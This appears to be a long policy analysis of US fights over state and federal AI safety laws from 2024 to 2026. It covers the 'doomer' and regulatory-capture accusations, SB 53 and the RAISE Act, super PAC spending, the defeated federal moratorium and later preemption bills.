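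Others made similar accusations without using the word "doomer". In his 2024 speech, Cruz accused entrepreneurs of hyping their own inventions, and the draft executive order blamed a "fear-based" strategy. Journalists also stretched the term. When Sacks warned at Davos of a "fit of pessimism", Bove, not Sacks, connected this to an "AI doomer mindset". One of the examples was Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building data centres, which has little to do with rogue AI. In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). That week he also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

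The charge contains two claims that do not fit together well. One is that sincere believers exaggerate the danger and have persuaded legislators to share their fears. The other is that AI companies pretend to be alarmed to burden their competitors. The same person cannot be both sincerely afraid and pretending to be. Sacks made both claims in the autumn of 2025, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture in October and the donors of propaganda in November.

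Economists have a standard way to reconcile the two claims. In the 1980s Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers gained because the laws closed their legal competitors. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay. On this view, companies profit from laws that believers defend on moral grounds. The two claims are then compatible only if they describe different people, so each needs its own evidence.

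### Who wrote and sponsored the bills

SB 1047 provides the most support for the first claim. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of SB 1047's three sponsors. In 2023 the center organised a one-sentence public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. One of the center's main funders was Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gives most of his money.

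The other two sponsors had different backgrounds. Encode Justice, now called Encode, began as a student campaign against using algorithms in bail decisions. Economic Security California Action works on incomes and corporate power, and was particularly interested in the bill's plan for a public computing cluster.

Encode and Economic Security also sponsored SB 53, this time with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Some of the people were the same. Nathan Calvin, who speaks for Encode on state legislation, previously worked for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, according to the biography attached to Encode's copy of Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes The Wall Street Journal describing some state AI policies as "championed by nonprofit groups tied to the effective-altruism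 movement".

So Sacks was right that a fairly small network had an important part in the California bills. But it is hard to describe SB 53 as purely the work of doomers, because it also drew on advice from academics. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of them to advise on frontier AI, and their report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which became the core of the law. One of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047.

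The RAISE Act's main sponsors were legislators with their own reasons for interest. One of them, Alex Bores, is a former computer engineer who left the software company Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). His engineering background makes him a poor match for another complaint about state legislators, made by Josh Vlasto, who helps run the political fund Leading the Future. Vlasto told TechCrunch, in a story reprinted by BusinessGhana, that laws "keep popping up" from people without the necessary technical expertise.

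The $1 billion figure is a poor measure of spending on these laws. It comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk, and Roytburg reports that it covers efforts to "study or mitigate" the danger, which include technical research as well as advocacy. One of the donors Weiss-Blatt names is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, more than a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Weiss-Blatt still has a point that a movement so dependent on a few donors is not grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups are "more fragmented and less sinister" than they appear on the map, since many of them share a vocabulary without coordinating.

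### What the companies did

Anthropic, the company Sacks accused of feigning alarm to shut out rivals, asked in July 2024 for changes that would have weakened SB 1047, including a limit on the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted many of the changes, Anthropic gave the bill what Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, calls "tentative support". This does not quite fit the accusation, because a company trying to shut out rivals should have favoured strict laws that were hardest on small competitors.

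Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It was less keen on New York's RAISE Act. When the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark said that the company had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. That worry counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted the law to eliminate them. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the softened version of the bill.

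OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had made equivalent commitments to the federal government or under the European Union's code of practice. That would have cut duplicate paperwork but given California less control. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. Google and Meta belong to NetChoice, which asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Andreessen Horowitz criticised all three bills.

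The thresholds also count against the simplest version of the capture theory, because SB 53's main duties fall on large developers, including Anthropic, and not on start-ups. A company trying to keep out smaller competitors would have asked for rules that burdened start-ups instead.

A more plausible version is that Anthropic wanted to burden its large competitors. It already published a safety framework and tested its models for dangerous abilities, so it had to do little more to comply with the law. A less careful rival would have to spend more to catch up. The companies' public positions don't rule this out. But any safety rule, good or bad, is cheapest for the companies that already follow it, so this advantage doesn't show that the alarm was fake.

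Some people who don't support preemption are also suspicious of the companies' motives. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (September 2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly. They thought the government could use existing laws.

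OpenAI's later conduct fits poorly with the idea that alarm about AI was mainly a tool Anthropic used against OpenAI. By June 2026, according to Politico, OpenAI was supporting stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models.

### Money for and against state regulation

Leading the Future, the largest political fund on the industry's side, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly candidates from both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Its best-known backers are Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November it started a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override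 state laws. Nathan Leamer, who runs its advocacy arm, Build American AI, told TechCrunch that he supported preemption even without new federal consumer protections for AI, because he thought existing laws on fraud and product liability were enough.

The network had received $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By April 2026 it was announcing a total of more than $140 million, including its affiliates, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders can't check all of that total because Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed notes.

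Public First, a rival to Leading the Future, formed a few months after it to support candidates who favour stronger rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, which Anthropic said "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (quoted in WYSU, 2026). *The AI Factions*, a guide published by the Higher Ground Institute, reports that Anthropic's gifts had reached $40 million by November (Gage, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, but that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million that could be used for them (Sledge, 2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead Public First, told the Associated Press that the network had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

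The two sides are not clearly divided by company. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future, which their president funds. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from Leading the Future on 1 June 2026, but Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that one of the fund's operatives had described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say". Meta set up its own political committees. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $65 million in two that had spent nothing and $1.9 million spent through others.

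AI-focused super PACs that favoured stricter rules had spent $44.4 million on candidates by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side, according to figures Gage compiled. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups more worried about corporate power than about catastrophe.

Hardly any of this money could have helped pass the catastrophic-risk laws. Leading the Future launched two months after New York passed the RAISE Act and a month before Newsom signed SB 53, and Public First did not yet exist. The super PACs were fighting over what would happen to legislators who had already acted and what Congress would do next.

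The lobbying over the moratorium in June 2025 involved smaller and more varied groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Congress against it, telling The Texas Tribune that states needed to be able to respond to new worries about jobs and online safety. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were among the Republican senators most opposed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared losing a new state law against AI-generated child pornography. These people had ordinary political reasons to oppose Cruz, though they may also have been useful allies for groups worried about extinction.

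### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first major target in November 2025, when he was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Its main charge was that he was bought, not that he was a doomer. Vlasto told the Associated Press that "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" would spend millions to elect Bores. Bores's opponents made similar arguments in debates.

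Vlasto was right about the spending, although the campaign against Bores had helped attract it. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Politico counts more than $18 million in advertising for him, about $12 million of it from Public First's network. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged $3.5 million and said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". Sledge calculates that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, 42 percent of it for or against Bores.

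On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39 percent to 35 with most of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future had opposed Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, but Lasher had co-sponsored the act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

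Each side could claim something from the result. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed the RAISE Act, told Politico that supporters of regulation were trying to spin an embarrassing loss. Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). If so, the attacks and the money spent on his behalf probably both made him better known. Lasher also had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

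Leading the Future became more cautious after that. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. It lost all three competitive races that Gage identifies, including South Carolina's Senate race, on which it had spent $4.8 million. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with support from Public First's network, but most of the Republicans the network backed lost.

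These results are a poor measure of what voters think about AI safety laws. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a Republican who lost in that kind of year would probably have lost with or without AI money. The election did show that a politician can write a catastrophic-risk law and still win an election. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill had drawn pressure from the White House, also won his race for the state senate in June, after campaigning against AI industry money.

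### Public opinion

If most Americans wanted AI regulated, it would be harder to argue that a small group had imposed these laws on them. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want this answer, and the question made the tradeoff explicit. But it combined AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have chosen the rules because of data security.

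More recent polls are consistent with this but less detailed. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57 percent of voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, though that question was not about legislation. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, AI rose faster in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. In NBC's November exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the wording makes it impossible to separate fear of AI from anger about electricity bills.

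None of these polls included a question about the moratorium, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They suggest that support for some kind of AI safety rule was broad but, until recently, not very strong. A small group could still have decided what the rules should be. Much technical legislation is written that way, since voters can want safety without having views on the technical details.

Sacks would say that the donors bought this opinion. He cited a survey, published by Stanford University, in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought that AI would do more good than harm. But the American figure had risen by four points since 2022, while the donors were supposedly spreading pessimism. Sacks himself said at Davos that optimism was much lower in Western countries generally, which American advocacy groups are unlikely to have caused. Adelstein objected that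 most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the risks the donors emphasise.

### What a law's origin can tell us

Even if effective altruists had written every word of SB 53, the law would have the same requirements, costs and effect on risk. Rejecting a law because of who proposed it is an example of the genetic fallacy. Opponents of preemption can make this mistake too. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who have written a book on AI and democracy, argue that companies' real motive for complaining about a patchwork of state laws is to avoid accountability. They may be right about the motive, but the patchwork could still be a problem.

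Who is behind a claim does matter when a legislator can't check it directly. Few legislators can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so they have to decide whom to believe, and a witness's income is relevant to that. So is independence, because twenty warnings of the same danger from organisations that share a donor are weaker evidence than twenty from people with nothing in common. Weiss-Blatt's map and a list of Leading the Future's donors are both useful for this purpose. Test results and incidents that outsiders can examine depend much less on anyone's reputation.

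Knowing who influenced a law can also help readers decide which clauses to read most carefully. The companies' influence on the catastrophic-risk laws is easiest to see in the provisions legislators removed, such as New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Leading the Future had opposed the RAISE Act as Bores first wrote it but accepted the amended version, according to the Associated Press.

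## What the arguments achieved, from the 99–1 vote to the bills of 2026

After four in the morning on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The moratorium had more support than that margin suggests, as a weaker version had seemed likely to survive only hours earlier. The senators who led the removal were concerned about harms other than catastrophe.

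### The deal that failed

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz worked out a compromise with Blackburn that cut the moratorium from ten years to five. According to CFO Dive, a trade publication, the deal exempted state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last exemption was meant to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act. On Monday morning Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the deal as a "pragmatic compromise", and Cruz said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

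Blackburn rejected it later that day. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and online privacy. That night she joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the whole provision. Cantwell had already introduced the same amendment with Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, but a Republican co-sponsor made it much more dangerous to Cruz.

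The amendment to remove the moratorium needed a simple majority, so a tie would have left the moratorium in the bill. Democrats and the independents who vote with them held 47 seats. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were among the moratorium's firmest Republican opponents, and their votes would have brought the total to 50. Blackburn's would have made 51, enough to pass the amendment. This is only a rough guide to how the Senate would have voted if the deal had held, because other Republicans may have had private doubts.

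People on both sides thought the moratorium could have survived. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, told Brown and O'Brien that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

Without Blackburn's support, Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, withdrew the compromise, urged the Senate to remove the provision and voted for the removal. The 99 votes probably also included senators who would have voted for his compromise a day earlier. By then, a vote to keep the provision would have achieved nothing and put a senator on record against many state officials. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell counted 17 Republican governors and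 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He also opposed Trump's budget bill, so his vote may not have been a simple endorsement of the moratorium.

Republican leaders had another reason to drop the moratorium. The budget bill passed later that day by 51 votes to 50, with three Republicans against it and Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The bill would have failed if the moratorium had led one more Republican to vote against it.

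### Whom Cruz blamed

According to Brown and O'Brien, Cruz said that those who "hated the moratorium" included China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" that wanted to use state rules to "mandate woke AI". He did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also campaigned against it.

Cruz returned to the complaint about political bias that he had made against Colorado's law. He did not mention people who fear an AI catastrophe, though Americans for Responsible Innovation had lobbied against the measure. If he had thought such people were behind the resistance, this was an obvious time to say so.

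The winners did not talk about catastrophe any more than he did. Cantwell said that the Senate had refused to "run over good state consumer protection laws", and gave robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples. The exemptions that Blackburn negotiated and then rejected would not have protected laws on catastrophic risk, so for a day or two she was apparently willing to let the moratorium cover such laws for five years.

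The vote protected catastrophic-risk laws, though it is poor evidence that senators wanted to protect them. Under the compromise, the pause would have lasted until about mid-2030. Legislators in California and New York might still have passed their bills, but they would have had much less reason to spend months negotiating them.

### The defence bill

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the defence bill. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes one every year. The Byrd rule does not apply to it, so Republicans no longer needed to disguise preemption as a condition on spending.

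Trump supported the attempt on social media, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". This repeats the patchwork charge without addressing whether the states' fears were justified. Andy Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, quotes the post in an article for the Washington Legal Foundation.

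The defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so at least seven Democrats would have had to accept preemption. The Republicans who had opposed the moratorium in the summer still had the same concerns about child safety and states' rights. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure, and Congress left it out.

Trump signed his executive order a few days later. The draft had leaked on 19 November, while House leaders were still considering the defence bill, so the order was not simply a reaction to the defeat. But after two failures in Congress, it was the only part of the campaign still making progress.

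### How the administration carried out the order

The Justice Department acted first, setting up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March 2026 deadline to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, although some online summaries wrongly say it published the list that day.

The Axios article *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported on 24 April that three tasks due on 11 March were still unfinished or unannounced. Commerce had produced neither the list nor its rules tying broadband money to state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not explained when the consumer protection law it enforces might override state rules that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs". A White House official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead, and an FTC spokesman said the commission's statement would "come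 out very soon". On 22 June, WLF reported that all three were still missing.

The delay mattered most for California's SB 53. The part of the order that most directly threatened it was the FCC's consideration of a federal disclosure standard, and that had stalled because the FCC's deadline depended on Commerce publishing its list.

The threat to withhold broadband money was also uncertain. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) reports that Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee on 10 February that the administration would spend the leftover BEAD funds "according to the statute". When Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked how the order fitted with that statute, Lutnick replied that he was not "sufficiently familiar to answer". State lawmakers estimated that Texas and North Carolina, neither of which has a catastrophic-risk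 law, each had more than $1 billion at stake.

### The request to list the RAISE Act

Two House Republicans did ask the administration to target a catastrophic-risk law. On 19 February, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York wrote to Lutnick, asking him to put their own states' laws, the Colorado AI Act and the RAISE Act, on the list. According to S&P Global, they argued that the RAISE Act applied so broadly that New York had become a "de facto national regulator".

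Cruz and Krishnan had made the same objection about California, and it does not require the danger to be speculative.

Ryan Thompson, a lawyer who advises companies on AI rules, told S&P Global that the most likely targets were instead the Colorado AI Act and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts how companies collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. He advised companies to keep obeying state laws until a court blocked them.

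The same article contains some evidence against the patchwork charge. In May 2025, Sam Altman told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules. But Bryan McGowan of the consulting firm KPMG told S&P Global that most large companies were building a single system for managing AI, based on international standards, rather than one for each state. KPMG had barely changed its own system since 2023, although governments had proposed thousands of rules since then. McGowan sells this kind of advice, and most of his clients use AI without training frontier models. Still, his account suggests that a business can often meet many similar rules at once.

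### What reached the courts

The administration's first success in court came against Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the state enforcing the Colorado AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to WLF, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement that day, and the court blocked it completely three days later.

Supporters of the order can fairly count this as a victory, though Colorado was already willing to replace the act. It is weaker evidence of how the administration's arguments would fare against a state that fought back, as Scott Wiener promised California would. Jung points out that the department depended on a private company to bring the Colorado case and would find it harder to sue a state on its own. Lawsuits can also challenge only one law at a time.

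ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from 14 June, reported no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld money from a state. The claim about going to court is too strong given the Colorado case, but the administration had apparently not started a lawsuit of its own. Neither the Colorado case nor the later one over Minnesota's "nudify" ban involved a catastrophic-risk law. As of mid-June 2026, there was no sign that the administration had challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court, although Bullock had called a challenge to SB 53 probable.

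Informal pressure may have achieved more. Axios reported that the White House was taking a "whack-a-mole" approach, contacting legislators in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. Republican legislators have more reason than Democrats to listen to a Republican president, so this method worked best in the states least likely to pass a law like New York's.

In general, it did not stop the states. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that some sponsors were Republicans. Illinois's catastrophic-risk bill passed with almost unanimous support from both parties. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," said its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, when asked about Trump's threat.

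### The White House asks Congress again

In March 2026, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the proposal to Congress that the December order had called for. Axios describes it as four pages of priorities rather than a detailed plan. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and, according to the Associated Press, to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. The argument was again about burden, which could include the cost of responding to an imaginary danger, but the phrase "undue burdens" does not specify which dangers are imaginary.

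Blackburn released her own draft the same month. She had done more than any other Republican to defeat the moratorium, yet her bill would preempt conflicting state laws, and she said she wanted "to solve the patchwork of state laws". Her position had changed less than this suggests, because her objection in July 2025 was that Congress was removing state protections before it had passed any of its own.

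Cantwell's position was similar. On the day the moratorium failed, she said the vote would let senators "work together nationally" on a federal framework. In 2026 she and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, supported a bill to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, permanent and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this could let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so preempt state laws without saying so. That seems unlikely if the practices remain voluntary, because a company can follow them and a state law at the same time.

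Some of the people who defeated Cruz had therefore accepted the patchwork charge. They agreed that one national standard would be better than many state ones, but wanted to see that standard before preempting state laws.

### The White House and dangerous models

The charge that the harms were speculative fared worse. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in what administration officials said and did afterwards. Some talked about balancing innovation with safety, and even considered requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, as drug companies must do with the Food and Drug Administration.

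In early June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. On 12 June, the administration used its export powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. According to Bullock, this was in effect an order to withdraw the model from the public.

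The administration's draft order of November 2025 dismissed the premise of California's SB 53 as speculative. In June 2026, the administration forced a company to withdraw a model before anyone had shown that it had caused a disaster. SB 53 gives California no power to do anything like that. Trump had complained in December 2025 about companies needing approval from 50 states, but Bullock calls the June decision a "de facto licensing regime" run by the federal government.

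The episode is imperfect evidence that the White House had come to fear AI. Commentators disagreed about how serious the vulnerability was, and some speculated about the administration's motives towards Anthropic, which Sacks had already accused of fear-mongering. Lutnick, whose department imposed the controls, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. But the government could hardly justify the order without treating the danger as real, whatever its officials privately believed.

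### The Great American AI Act

The draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, combined the charge that state laws formed a patchwork with the view that AI's harms were real, the opposite of the earlier charge that they were speculative. Its main sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support the bill.

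Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the main terms. Developers with revenue over $500 million would have to publish a framework covering catastrophic risk, which the draft defines by much the same thresholds as SB 53. They would face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. Bullock found that parts of the draft copied SB 53 "almost verbatim". CAISI would write the detailed rules and get $100 million a year.

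In return, for three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In a published explanation of which laws this covered, Trahan's office named the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and said that the bill would "federalize" them. State attorneys general could still enforce the resulting federal standards.

The moratorium had covered catastrophic-risk laws only because its wording was broad. This bill's sponsors named those laws explicitly and planned to override them because they thought the rules were good enough to apply nationwide. A supporter of the bill could accept all of the California legislature's findings about catastrophic risk and still want to end the state's role in managing it.

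This did not satisfy many people who wanted such rules. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by current state laws into a federal maximum. His group had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state before she released the draft. Anthropic argued that courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour. House Democrats' AI commission said that the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of the commission's leaders, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, opposed any preemption of the states.

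None of these objections depended on whether AI was dangerous. In the summer of 2026, the sponsors and their critics were arguing about how much protection Congress should provide before taking power from the states.

### Cruz and the Senate draft

Cruz's position had changed by September. Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) that Cruz was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz wrote on X that the bill would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". In July 2024 he had dismissed existential dangers from AI as "all theoretical".

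According to the Senate aides and others who spoke to Rozen, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, which one aide said included the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

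These terms are closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, and Cruz had said that laws like SB 1047 would cripple American AI. He was now negotiating over a federal power to stop releases while also seeking to end state laws that did not include that power.

Cruz had not necessarily accepted all of this. The negotiators had published no text, and Klobuchar or Cantwell, rather than he, may have been pressing for the strongest terms. His post committed him only to doing something about biological and nuclear threats, and did not mention cyberattacks or loss of control. His 2025 call for one federal standard is also compatible with a strict one, though the September bill has little of the light touch he had praised in the regulation of the early internet.

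The table compares the main proposals of 2026, including a draft by Anthropic that leaked in October. None relied on the charge that doomers were behind the state laws.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What Congress would add | Patchwork charge | Speculative-harm charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Those that impose "undue burdens" | Protections for children, intellectual property and free speech | Explicit | Left open |
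| Great American AI Act, June | Those regulating AI development, for three years | Rules modelled on SB 53, with licensed auditors | Explicit | Abandoned |
| Senate draft, September | Those on certain risks, such as biological weapons | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and a power to block releases | Implied | Abandoned |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Some, in wording Anthropic said it would change | A power to block a model by proving imminent catastrophic risk in court | Implied | Abandoned |

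*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators disagreed over who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, and Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Cruz had cancelled a committee session scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

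By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that he was "frustrated by that". Any committee session would have to wait until after the November election, in the "lame duck" weeks before the new Congress met in January. Cruz also blocked a separate bill to create an AI safety board. That doesn't by itself show that he had returned to his view of 2024, because a senator can oppose a new agency and still think the danger is real.

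### Trump and the autumn of 2026

Trump was less consistent than the bills. On 14 September 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). The word combines the speculative-harm and doomer charges, because it implies both that the danger does not exist and that somebody invented it. This was a stronger claim than anything in the order he had signed nine months earlier, and he made it after that summer's incidents had given the critics much less reason to believe it.

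The next day, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described how the technology industry's increasingly urgent warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington. This made it harder to sustain the charge that companies were frightening legislators to win favourable rules, since any such strategy was not working on the federal government. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) likewise found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation.

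Two weeks later, Trump met AI executives at the White House, and House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared beside them. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports.

Trump then softened a little. On 4 October, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November, he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's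 *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

These later remarks no longer treat the danger as invented. They are closer to the argument Cruz made with his joke about American killer robots, that the risk may be real but losing to China would be worse. That argument can justify opposing a strict law at any level of government, so it is no particular reason to prefer federal rules to state ones.

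### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of causing a "state regulatory frenzy", had written a federal bill that would override some state laws. Politico published the confidential text, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

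The leak complicates the charge of regulatory capture. If Anthropic had wanted as many state laws as possible to burden its competitors, it would have had little reason to propose overriding any of them. Its bill fits better with what Dario Amodei wrote in June 2025, that a federal transparency standard could eventually supersede state laws. Yet by drafting its own regulation in private, Anthropic did something close to what Cruz described in 2024, when he accused AI companies of placing their people where they could write the rules. The safety advocates who objected to the draft shared that concern, but they feared that Anthropic would get rules that were too weak.

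The election reduced the chances of a bill written mainly by Republicans. Democrats won enough seats to take control of the House in January 2027, and Republicans already needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so Cruz's next attempt at preemption will need Democratic support in both chambers.
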